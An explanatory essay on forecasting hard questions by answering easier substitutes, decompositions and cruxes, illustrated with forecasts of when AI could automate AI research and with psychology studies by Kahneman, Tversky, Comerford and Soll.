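# Forecasting a Target by Answering Easier Questions: Substitution, Decomposition and AI Timelines

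## What it means to forecast a substitute question

Forecasting means estimating the answer to a question about the future, usually as a probability, a quantity or a date. When a question is too hard to answer directly, forecasters often answer an easier, related one. Psychologists have studied people who do this without noticing, and decision analysts recommend doing it deliberately, by breaking a problem into parts that people know something about.

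The *target question* is the one the forecaster wants to answer. The *substitute question* is an easier, related one whose answer goes into the forecast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses similar terms in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. A post on the economics site Econlib (2012) quotes his definitions, in which the target question is the assessment a person intends to produce and the "heuristic question" is the simpler one the person answers instead.

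One target question is when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do the work of AI researchers without human help. Such systems could also design their own successors, so the date matters for predicting how fast AI might advance afterwards. This had not happened by late 2026. Inc. Russia, a business news site, summarises a letter that the UK government's AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister on 30 November. According to the summary, in August the Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks at their developer, Anthropic, which had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

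A forecaster can make a *direct forecast*, known in the older literature as a global or holistic estimate, by giving a date or probability for the target as a whole. Alternatively, the forecaster can answer an easier question.

### Four easier questions

*How impressive are today's systems?* *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist as the strongest demonstration to date of automating research from start to finish. The system generates research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, writes up the results and reviews its own paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. Suppose a forecaster reads about this, finds it remarkable and says "within three years". Quite possibly she never considered the date and simply turned the strength of her impression into a number of years.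 Another reader, who focuses on the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, will be less impressed and name a later date in the same way.

In *unnoticed substitution*, a person answers an easier question in place of the one asked without realizing it. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. Kahneman's 2002 Nobel lecture describes it as assessing one attribute of a thing by using a related attribute that comes to mind more readily. For example, someone asked for the probability that one basketball team will beat another may map an impression of the teams' relative strength onto the probability scale, normally without being aware of it. *5 Second Level*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example of someone noticing the substitution. The writer's wife mentioned an article on diagnosing depression, and the writer immediately thought of never having been depressed. The answer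 came suspiciously fast, and was probably based on the writer's mood at that moment rather than a review of the past ten years.

*When will AI systems solve a named benchmark?* A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so this question will one day have a clear answer. The forecaster knows that it differs from the target and uses it as a *measurable stand-in*. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that comes fairly close to the target. In this test, InnovationEval, an AI agent has 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and must invent a new technique for the later stages of training a model. The researchers compare the gains from its technique with those in a recent human-written paper that the agent has never seen.

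"When will an AI agent match the paper?" is much easier to settle than the target. But Owen and Bye stress that AI research involves a wide range of activities, and the test covers only some of them. It leaves out deciding what to work on, which the prompt already specifies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's use of coding agents into six phases of research, the first of which is deciding what to work on. It reports that high-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

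To get from the benchmark's date to the target's, the forecaster needs a *linking assumption*, a belief about how one answer bears on the other. She might assume that the two dates coincide, or that the target follows two years later. The link can be weak even when the measurement is good. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code its research teams generate is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain.

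A forecast that uses a substitute question can contain two errors. *Estimation error* is the error in answering the substitute question. *Gap error* is the difference between the true answers to the substitute and the target. Say the forecaster expects agents to solve the benchmark in 2028 and gives 2028 as her date for the target. Agents solve it in 2027, and the target arrives in 2031. Her estimate for the benchmark was one year late, and the benchmark was solved four years before the target arrived. Her forecast for the target was only three years early because the two errors happened to partly cancel.

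*Decomposition* means deliberately splitting the target into subquestions and combining their answers by a stated rule. For example, a forecaster can estimate a date by asking how much computing power the work needs and when that much will be affordable. Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster’s Toolbox* describes three steps, which are breaking the big question into subquestions, estimating each one independently, and recombining the estimates. Decomposition is appealing because people often know more than they think. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) imagine asking people for the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. Most would say they have no idea, yet they would reject both 100 million and 1,000.

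In an invented example of the computing-power version, the system would take 1,000 times the computing power that a developer can afford today, and the affordable amount quadruples every year. Since 4⁵ = 1,024, the date is about five years away. Getting the date from these two numbers takes no further judgment, but the rule for doing so is still a linking assumption. It holds only if computing power is what limits researchers and they will know how to use it as soon as they can pay for it. If they are missing an idea instead, correct answers to both subquestions will give the wrong date.

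The meaning of "decomposition" varies. MacGregor and Armstrong reserve the word for breaking a quantity into factors to multiply, and note that an additive breakdown is usually called disaggregation or segmentation. The book chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* applies it to both. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) uses it more loosely still: the forecaster breaks a broad issue into "drivers" that influence it and finds "signals", specific metrics or events that show how each driver is trending. Managers, analysts and subject experts then help combine the separate forecasts into a dashboard, report or index. The procedure is sensible but has no fixed rule of combination, and most such signals inform the big question without determining its answer.

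A *crux* is a subquestion whose answer would change the forecast of the target. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100. Knowing the average global temperature in 2040 would help answer that question, but much would remain uncertain.

An example from AI dates from autumn 2026. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

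The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates immediately after the METR report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the report, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought it likely to arrive during 2027, and they name the report as the biggest reason for the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but still puts the chance for 2027 somewhat under 50%.

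A crux's *value of information* is how much we expect learning its answer to reduce our uncertainty about the target. This depends on how likely each answer is and how far it would move the forecast. Less than three months before the METR report, Kokotajlo's version of the group's model implied a chance below 4% of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November. Given that estimate, the question would have seemed less worth asking to him than it turned out to be.

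The four cases differ in whether the forecaster knows of the switch, and in whether the easier answers fix the answer to the target.

| Easier question | Kind of substitution | Does the forecaster know? | Do the answers fix the target's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How impressive are today's systems? | Unnoticed substitution | No | No |
| When will AI systems solve a named benchmark? | Measurable stand-in | Yes | Only through an added linking assumption |
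| How much computing power does the work need, and when will that be affordable? | Decomposition | Yes | Yes, if the combining rule is right |
| Will a certain event happen by next year? | Crux | Yes | No, they shift the forecast |

The same question can be used in more than one of these ways. A forecaster who gives the benchmark's date as her date for the target is using the benchmark as a stand-in. If she forms her forecast in some other way and adjusts it when the benchmark result comes in, the benchmark is a crux. A newspaper reader who mistakes the benchmark's date for the date of automated research has made an unnoticed substitution, even if the forecaster was careful.

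### Targets that sound alike

A small change of wording can also change the target. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That date is a company's goal rather than a forecast, and the planned system would work under human supervision, so the date does not answer the question about research without human help.

The term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has the same problem. Here it means AI that can do virtually all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, but definitions differ, and some are much easier to meet. Lifland and colleagues use a related, demanding concept, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' forecasting questions, a system counts as having AGI-like capabilities if it is very good at programming and at answering hard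 questions in diverse subjects. AGI in the broad sense also requires more than automating AI research, since a system might be an excellent AI researcher and a poor lawyer. The AI Futures forecasters think their AI researcher is likely to arrive in 2027, but their estimates of the chance that the broader system arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

### Conditional probabilities and base rates

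A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event, A, given that another, B, has happened, written P(A | B). McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with made-up figures for an infection. A person's probability of infection starts at 10%. Learning that the person has been vaccinated halves it to 5%, and then learning that they have been exposed to the virus multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%.

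Forecasts often include a condition that readers leave out. The AI Futures forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slowdown has a 20% probability, and that the AI researcher has a 60% probability of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one. The unconditional probability is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, so a reader who quotes 60% as the unconditional forecast is answering the conditional question instead.

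A *base rate* is how common something is in a relevant group, before one looks at the particular case. Kahneman discusses Tom W., a fictitious graduate student described only by a short personality sketch. The base rate for each field Tom might study is that field's share of all graduate students. For OpenAI's goal of March 2028, one possible base rate is the share of dated technical goals that AI companies have met on time. OpenAI says that by its own measurements it met its previous goal, an "automated research intern" by September 2026. But one case gives little basis for estimating a rate, and someone would have to decide which other goals belong in the group.

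### Measuring the error

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. If f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), the score on one question is (f − o)², and the forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Scores range from 0 for perfect accuracy to 1 for perfect inaccuracy, so lower is better (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*). The low end of the AI Futures range is a 35% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. That forecast scores (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225 if it does and 0.35² = 0.1225 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

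The Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome to encourage honest forecasts. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that a forecaster does best under this score by reporting what she really believes. If she believes 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, it worsens to 0.30. If the score were just the distance between forecast and outcome, exaggerating would improve her expected score from 0.42 to 0.30.

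For quantities, MacGregor and Armstrong use the *error ratio*, which is the larger of the estimate and the correct answer divided by the smaller. If the truth is 20 million, guesses of 5 million and 80 million both have an error ratio of 4. For dates, the ratio should compare waiting times, because the ratio of calendar years is meaningless. If a forecaster in 2026 says 2030 for something that arrives in 2040, the waiting times are 4 and 14 years, so the error ratio is 3.5, whereas the calendar years would give 1.005.

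Scores of this kind do not yet exist for forecasts of the automation of AI research, because the outcome is still unknown. Evidence about the methods has to come from questions whose answers researchers already know or soon will. Accuracy on the substitute question is not evidence that a method works, since forecasters choose substitutes for being easy. A fair test of whether substitution reduces error compares a forecast made through the easier question with a direct forecast of the same target, and scores both against the same outcome.

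## Answering an easier question without noticing

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, explain unnoticed substitution with a model that separates quick, associative thinking (System 1) from slower reasoning that follows rules (System 2). When a target is hard to assess, System 1 immediately produces an answer to an easier question. People could then use System 2 to catch the switch, but often they do not. Kahneman describes people's monitoring of their own judgements as normally quite lax, so they passively endorse many answers they never examined. If this account is right, prompting people to make the comparison the question requires should change their answers.

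Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner call this substitution a "bait and switch" in *Superforecasting*, their book about unusually accurate forecasters. In one of its examples, the question is whether tests on the exhumed body of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. A forecaster with strong opinions about Israel might instead answer whether Israel would have poisoned him. According to Biopolitics and Bionews's (2016) notes on the book, the forecaster should ask whether polonium is still detectable years after a death, and who, including Palestinian enemies, could have put it in his body before or after he died. The tests could therefore find polonium even if Israel did not poison him, or fail to find it if Israel did but too little remained.

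People can make the same switch when they judge a forecast afterwards. Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes *Superforecasting* on the American intelligence agencies' mistaken forecasts about Iraq. It is hard to decide whether the agencies' judgement was reasonable at the time, because that means ignoring what everyone has learned since. People may instead answer the easy question of whether it was correct, and sincerely believe they have answered the hard one.

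### Predictions as extreme as impressions

Because researchers can't watch someone swap one question for another, they can test for it by asking one group the easy question and another the hard one, then checking whether the answers match. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, did this with descriptions of college freshmen, supposedly written by a counsellor after an interview. Each consisted of five adjectives, such as "intelligent", "self-confident" and "hard-working". For each one, an evaluation group of 38 people estimated what percentage of the class had descriptions indicating higher academic ability. A prediction group of 36 read the same descriptions and predicted each student's grades and class standing at the end of the year.

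The prediction is much more uncertain than the evaluation. The counsellor may have misjudged the student, and a promising student may fall ill or lose interest. Predictions should therefore be closer to the class average than evaluations, by an amount that depends on how well such descriptions predict grades. But the two groups gave about equally extreme answers. The standard deviation of the answers averaged 25.7 percentile points for the evaluations and 24.0 for the predictions, and the difference was not statistically significant. With paragraph-length reports instead of adjectives, the figures were 22.2 for 37 evaluators and 21.4 for 63 predictors.

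The groups were small, and failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. But the difference should have been large, because predictions should vary as much as the grades themselves only if they are perfectly accurate. If the descriptions revealed nothing about grades, every student should get the same prediction.

Knowing about the uncertainty did not help much. Kahneman and Tversky report a master's thesis by Beyth, who gave statistics students seven paragraphs, each about a single practice lesson by a student teacher. Some students rated the lesson, some predicted the teacher's competence five years later, and some did both. The predictions did not differ significantly from the ratings, even when the same person gave both. Officers on an Israeli army selection board, who had long experience of assessing candidates, knew of research showing that their predictions correlated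 with final grades in officer school at only about 0.2 to 0.4. Yet in over 200 cases, the grades they predicted were spread as widely as the actual grades, except that they predicted too few failures.

The comparison also works for categories. Sixty-five people read a personality sketch of a graduate student, Tom W., and ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled the typical student in each. Another 114 people, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.97. The likelihood rankings correlated at −0.65 with other people's estimates of how many students each field had, so the psychology students tended to rank the fields thought to be larger as less likely. More than 95% of them thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, which by those estimates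 had about three times as many students. They also had little faith in the kind of personality test behind the sketch, with a median estimate that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23% of the time.

In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rates, telling 85 people that a set of personality descriptions came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and 86 others that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a base rate with new evidence, implies that the odds of "engineer" should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44 times as high in the second group, whatever the description. If people in the first group give a description a 50% chance of belonging to an engineer, those in the second should give it about 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%. One description, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant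 to his profession, so the right answers were 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%.

Some results show the limits of substitution. When people had no description, they used the base rates correctly and answered 30% and 70%. The small difference between 50% and 55% was also statistically significant, so people did not ignore the base rates completely. In another experiment, people predicted students' grades from scores on a test of mental concentration, and their predictions were as extreme as if they had been converting one measure of grades into another. When people were told that the same scores came from a test of sense of humour, their predictions were less extreme, though Kahneman and Tversky still judged them too extreme. A sense of humour doesn't seem like a measure of academic ability, which may be why people did not convert those scores directly into grades.

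Participants in these experiments made only a few judgements and never learned the outcomes, whereas most earlier studies of prediction had given people many trials with feedback. This difference may help explain why psychologists' view of human judgement changed abruptly. Lejarraga and Hertwig recount that a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that probability theory and statistics were a sound basis for models of how people make inferences. Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion in 1974. But they had accepted in their 1973 paper that the outcome most typical of the evidence is often also the most likely. They designed their experiments around cases where the most typical outcome is not the most likely one, which is a good way to detect substitution but gives little idea of how often it spoils an ordinary forecast.

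### Asking about the economy in two ways

Comerford and Soll (2025), in *Partisan bias, attribute substitution, and the benefits of an indirect format*, test whether asking differently can prevent the switch. Their *direct format* is a single question about whether conditions will get better or worse. Their *indirect format* is a very small decomposition in which people give one rating of conditions now and another of conditions in a year's time, and the researchers calculate the trend by subtracting the first from the second.

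Answering the direct question soundly takes the same steps: rate the present, rate the future and compare them. Comerford and Soll suspect that many people skip the comparison and instead answer a question like "Is the economy good or bad now?" The two questions have different answers when the economy is weak but recovering, as the US economy was in April 2012.

In Study 1 they randomly assigned 518 US residents to one format or the other and asked them about the past year and the coming one. For the indirect format, they counted an answer as "better" if the later rating was higher than the earlier one. To compare the parties, they scored "worse" as −1, "same" as 0 and "better" as 1. The last column below gives the Democrats' average minus the Republicans'.

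| Period | Format | "Better" | "Worse" | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming year | Direct | 39% | 39% | 0.85 |
| Coming year | Indirect | 58% | 6% | 0.16 |
| Past year | Direct | 24% | 53% | 0.74 |
| Past year | Indirect | 44% | 17% | 0.36 |

Unemployment had fallen from 9% to 8.2% over the past year, and it fell to 7.5% over the next. By that measure, the indirect answers were more accurate for both periods. The respondents also answered questions about their household's finances and spending, a neighbour's finances and a nearby workplace. On every topic, those who got the direct format were more likely to say that things had worsened and would worsen.

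The gap between the parties shrinks because subtracting one of a person's ratings from the other removes any bias the two share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people both privately think the economy deserves 40 out of 100 now and 50 next year. One dislikes the president, which lowers both her ratings by 15 points, so she answers 25 and 35. The other likes him, which raises both ratings by 10 points, and answers 50 and 60. Both people's answers still imply an improvement of 10 points. In symbols, let v₁ and v₂ be a person's unbiased views of the two dates and b the bias. The ratings are r₁ = v₁ + b and r₂ = v₂ + b, so b cancels and r₂ − r₁ = v₂ − v₁. The average of the two ratings, which Comerford and Soll call the *indirect level*, still contains all of b.

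The answers about the coming year fit this explanation well. Being a Democrat correlated at 0.50 with the level of the indirect ratings and at 0.46 with direct forecasts, but at only 0.12 with the trend the indirect ratings implied. For the past year, the contrast was weaker (0.44 for the level, 0.28 for the implied trend) and not statistically significant. The bias cancels completely only if it is equally large in both ratings. Someone who thinks the president's policies will do increasing damage will mark down next year more than this year, so part of the bias will remain.

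### Checking the answers against opinion polls

Because "better" and "worse" are loose terms, Comerford and Soll ran two further studies on changes in poll ratings, where they could measure the error in percentage points. In Study 2a, in May 2019, they asked 1,177 Republicans and Democrats how far approval of President Donald Trump had moved in a year. In Study 2b, they asked 507 people about Joe Biden's favourability over three months. Each person answered in both formats, directly by saying whether the rating had risen or fallen and by how much, and indirectly by estimating how many out of every 100 Americans approved at each date.

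Trump's rating had risen by 4 points and Biden's had fallen by 3. The typical error, calculated as the square root of the average squared error, was much smaller in the indirect format:

| Rating | Direct format | Indirect format |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's approval over one year | 18.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Biden's favourability over three months | 27.7 points | 16.3 points |

Democrats gave the most striking direct answers, saying on average that Biden's rating had risen by 19 points. Their indirect answers were more realistic, though still wrong.

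The indirect format improved people's estimates, but they were still poor. Somebody who answered "no change" to both questions would have been off by only 4 points and 3 points, much less than the typical respondent in either format, though the survey did not allow that answer. Some people may also have misread the direct question and typed the rating itself, say 45, instead of the change in it. Comerford and Soll had tried to prevent this with a short quiz about calculating differences between ratings. If it happened anyway, part of the direct format's error comes from misreading rather than from feelings about the politician.

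### Isolating the substitution

Since each person in Studies 2a and 2b answered in both formats, Comerford and Soll could test for substitution within individuals. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome:

D = a + β₁(r₂ − r₁) + β₂(r₁ + r₂)/2 + error

D is a person's direct estimate of the change. The first factor is the change implied by that person's two ratings, and the second is the level, which is the average of those ratings. If people answer the question they were asked, the level should not matter once the implied change is known, so β₂ should be zero. A person who thinks approval rose from 30 to 34 should give the same direct answer, a rise of 4, as one who thinks it rose from 60 to 64.

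β₂ was 0.58 for Trump and 0.42 for Biden. In the Trump study, if two respondents' ratings implied the same change but one respondent's ratings averaged 10 points higher, that respondent's direct estimate would typically be about 6 points higher. With the level added, the regression explained 19% of the variation in direct answers for Trump, up from 10%, and 44% for Biden, up from 40%. The effect is therefore clear in both studies, but in the Biden study the implied change explains far more than the level adds.

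Study 3, run in June 2012, covered the economy again with different wording and finer scales. Its 610 respondents forecast business conditions a year ahead in both formats, in random order. Level again helped predict the direct forecasts, but adding it raised the explained variation only from 58% to 62%. In partisans' first answers, the gap between the parties was again smaller in the indirect format. This difference between formats was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

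The regression is more convincing for the polls than for the economy. In Study 3, people who gave higher ratings overall also tended to imply more improvement (correlation 0.28). Two rough ratings measure a person's belief about the trend imperfectly, so the level might partly reflect that belief, which would put β₂ above zero even without substitution. This is much less of a worry in Studies 2a and 2b, where level and implied change were almost uncorrelated (0.02 for Trump and −0.09 for Biden).

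### Cheerleading and ignorance

Partisans might also give answers they don't believe to make their own side look good. Comerford and Soll cite earlier experiments in which partisan differences shrank when researchers paid people for correct answers. Such cheerleading is harder in the indirect format, because someone who wants to praise the president's record must rate the present highly and remember to rate the past lower. A smaller gap between the parties in the indirect format therefore doesn't prove substitution.

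The Democrats' answers are better evidence. Barack Obama, a Democrat, was president in 2012, so if they were cheerleading they should have been more optimistic in the direct format. Instead, their average forecast was 0.41 in the direct format and 0.65 in the indirect one. Study 3 showed the same pattern. Substitution explains this easily, since memories of the financial crisis gave Democrats as well as Republicans gloomy associations with the economy. The Republicans' answers are more ambiguous. Their average was −0.44 in the direct format and 0.49 in the indirect one. Substitution would produce this difference, but so would disparaging a rival's record, and some of the difference may well come from insincere answers.

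Ignorance alone would not produce this pattern of answers. People who know nothing have to guess, and their guesses should split about evenly between "better" and "worse". The direct forecasts did split evenly, at 39% each, but when judging the past year, more than twice as many people chose "worse" as "better". Random assignment also means that the two groups should have been about equally knowledgeable on average, yet the indirect forecasts pointed clearly towards improvement.

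False beliefs about the facts cannot easily explain the difference either. Someone who believed the economy had been stronger a year earlier would have rated the past above the present, so the indirect format would have shown a decline too.

A harder objection is that both surveys about the economy took place during the same recovery, so anything that made respondents more cheerful would have made them look more accurate. The Biden study helps answer this objection, because its direct format made Democrats too optimistic. But Comerford and Soll acknowledge that they could check only five outcomes, too few for a proper test of accuracy. They also leave open which easier question people answered. It might have been how the economy makes them feel, what comes to mind about it, or what they have heard in the news lately.

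### When the quick answer is good enough

Substituting an evaluation for a prediction does no harm when the evidence almost determines the outcome. Kahneman and Tversky told one group how a student's grade average ranked within the class and asked them to estimate the average itself. The group was right to give extreme estimates for extreme ranks, because a student's rank almost determines the average.

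The quick answer can also be good enough for ranking cases. Suppose an admissions officer has ten equally reliable descriptions of students and wants to pick the three most promising. Moving every prediction the same proportion of the way towards the class average wouldn't change the order, so she would pick the same three. But if she has to say how likely each of them is to graduate, the same impressions will make her overconfident. Forecasting a date or a probability is like this second task. A forecaster who finds an AI system astonishing may be right to rank it above its predecessors and still have no good reason to say that automated research is three years away.

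Sometimes the substitute is better than anything the forecaster could work out directly. *Superforecasting* gives the example of people who cannot evaluate the evidence on climate change and answer with what most climate scientists believe. As Biopolitics and Bionews point out, that answer can be wrong but it can also be right, and it is hard to see how else a layperson could judge a technical subject. The substitution is sound if the scientists' opinion is good evidence about the climate, even if the layperson doesn't notice she has made it, but noticing lets her ask whether their opinion is good evidence.

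Some evidence suggests that people can learn to correct themselves. Tetlock and Gardner discuss *scope insensitivity*, in which the size of a problem barely affects people's answers. In the classic example, people would pay about $80 in extra taxes to stop birds drowning in oil ponds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. A forecaster makes a similar mistake if she gives a coup the same probability within three months as within a year. Tetlock and Gardner report that superforecasters were less prone to this than ordinary forecasters, though not immune. Tetlock guesses that they had corrected their first impressions so often, for instance by looking up the base rate first, that doing so had become automatic.

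## When a substitute's answer is a good guide to the target

Let T be the true answer to the target and S the true answer to the substitute. A forecaster estimates S and gives that estimate, F, as her forecast of T. Her error has two parts:

F − T = (F − S) + (S − T)

F − S is the estimation error, e, and S − T is the gap error, g. Squaring both sides and averaging over many forecasts gives the mean squared error:

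average (F − T)² = average e² + average g² + 2 × average (e × g)

Substitution pays only if this total is smaller than the mean squared error of a direct forecast.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasts of a benchmark's date typically miss by one year, that the benchmark's date typically differs from the date of automated AI research by four years, and that the two errors are unrelated. The typical error in using the benchmark forecast for the target is then √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1 years. That is better than a direct forecast that typically misses by five years, but worse than one that typically misses by three. Learning the benchmark's date exactly would only reduce the typical error from 4.1 years to 4, so further work on the easy question would barely help here. Studying the gap would help more, because if the target reliably comes about four years after the benchmark, the forecaster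 can add four years and remove most of the error.

The last term in the formula is zero when the errors are unrelated and positive when they tend to have the same sign. For example, an unexpected slowdown might delay the benchmark and delay automated research even more, so that both errors make the forecast too early. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical error rises from 4.1 to 4.6 years. With a correlation of −0.5, the errors partly cancel and the typical error falls to 3.6 years.

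### How strong the correlation has to be

If we measure each answer in standard deviations above or below its own average, the gap error depends on their correlation, r. We assume that the forecaster knows S exactly, so only gap error remains.

If she takes S at face value as her forecast of T, her mean squared error is 1 + 1 − 2r = 2 − 2r. If she ignores S and always forecasts T's average (the base rate), the error is 1. The best multiple of S to forecast is r × S, which shrinks S towards the average and has an error of r² − 2r² + 1 = 1 − r².

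| Correlation r | S at face value | Base rate only | S shrunk by r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Taking the substitute's answer at face value is more accurate than predicting the base rate only when r is above 0.5. Below that, even a forecaster who knows the substitute's answer perfectly would do better to ignore it than to copy it. The Israeli army officers in Kahneman and Tversky's paper made roughly this mistake. With correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, their mean squared error was 1.2 to 1.6 times what they would have got by predicting the average grade for everyone, assuming they had the average right.

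Shrinking works at any correlation, but the gains are modest unless r is high. At r = 0.5, it reduces the typical error by only 13%. The forecaster also has to know r. If she shrinks by some other factor k, her mean squared error is 1 − 2kr + k², which beats the base rate only if k is less than twice the true correlation. If she believes r is 0.8 when it is 0.3, her mean squared error is 1.16, compared with 1 for the base rate, so she would have done better without the substitute.

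Error in estimating S further raises the correlation she needs. If her estimate of S contains an unrelated error with variance v, the mean squared error from taking it at face value becomes 2 − 2r + v. Even at r = 0.8, her forecast is less accurate than the base rate once v is above 0.6.

Using several substitutes helps if they are not too similar. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses how to choose short-run questions that bear on outcomes decades away. Experts had been asked for early warning signs that correlate highly with the long-run outcome but little with each other, and they nominated three for a scenario in which AI disrupts white-collar work by about 2040.

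The arithmetic supports that advice. If two substitutes each correlate with the target at 0.5, one alone, properly shrunk, leaves a mean squared error of 0.75. The best combination of both leaves 0.50 if they are uncorrelated with each other, but 0.72 if they correlate at 0.8, so the second adds little. However, nobody can measure a correlation with an outcome that has not happened yet. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the simplest sets of indicators rest on informed people's hunches.

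### Yes-or-no questions

For events, the link between substitute and target consists of two conditional probabilities. Let S now mean that AI agents solve a certain benchmark by 2028 and T that AI automates AI research by 2028. Suppose a forecaster believes that P(S) = 0.7, P(T | S) = 0.5 and P(T | not S) = 0.1. Then

P(T) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38

If she reports 0.7 instead, she has answered the substitute. When the true probability is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². With q = 0.38, reporting 0.38 has an expected score of 0.236. Reporting 0.7 adds 0.32², or about 0.10, for a total of 0.338. Her opinion about the benchmark was correct, but she would have done better by reporting 0.5, which scores 0.25.

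### Why recombining coherent beliefs changes nothing

A forecaster's beliefs are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability. If she is coherent and believes the three numbers above, her direct forecast is already 0.38. Splitting the target into parts and recombining them gives her original forecast, whichever parts she chooses. The same is true of the expected value of a quantity or a date.

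When decomposition improves a forecast, the improvement must therefore come from something other than recombining the answers, possibly new research. Asking about the benchmark may lead the forecaster to look up recent scores, which she would not have done for the vaguer target. How much this helps depends on the subquestion's value of information.

The parts may also be less noisy than a direct answer, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose any probability she states is typically off by 0.10 because people don't give the same answer every time. If the errors in the three parts are independent, the recombined forecast is typically off by about 0.09, barely better than a direct answer. If all three parts are 0.10 too high, the forecast is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is 0.14 too high.

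Finally, decomposition can expose an inconsistency. Suppose she first gives 0.60 as her direct forecast, then states the three numbers that imply 0.38. At least one of the four has to change, but the arithmetic does not show which. She could lower the direct forecast to 0.38, or she could decide that she was too pessimistic about P(T | S) and raise it from 0.5 to about 0.81. Comerford and Soll's respondents were inconsistent in this way about the polls. The separate ratings were closer to the truth in that case, but the direct answer may be better in others.

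### What a surrogate has to capture

A correlation between a substitute and its target is enough for prediction if we expect the future to resemble the past, but it isn't enough to tell us what a new drug or policy will do. Doctors testing a cancer drug, for example, may measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting years to count deaths. This stand-in for the outcome they care about is called a *surrogate endpoint*.

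Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argues that correlation with the true outcome does not qualify a measure as a surrogate. He requires that a test for whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. In practice, this means that once we know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing which treatment she received tells us nothing more about her risk:

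risk given the surrogate and the treatment = risk given the surrogate alone

The surrogate must also carry some information about the risk.

This condition is hard to satisfy. Prentice considers using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for deaths from the disease in studies of mammography. Among women without an advanced cancer, the death rate must be the same whether or not they were offered screening, so the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. The same must be true among women with an advanced cancer, but a broad definition makes that less likely because it includes tumours that screening finds early enough to treat more successfully.

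A surrogate can also be valid for some treatments but not others. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

If a treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, it can improve the surrogate while making the outcome worse. This is called the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

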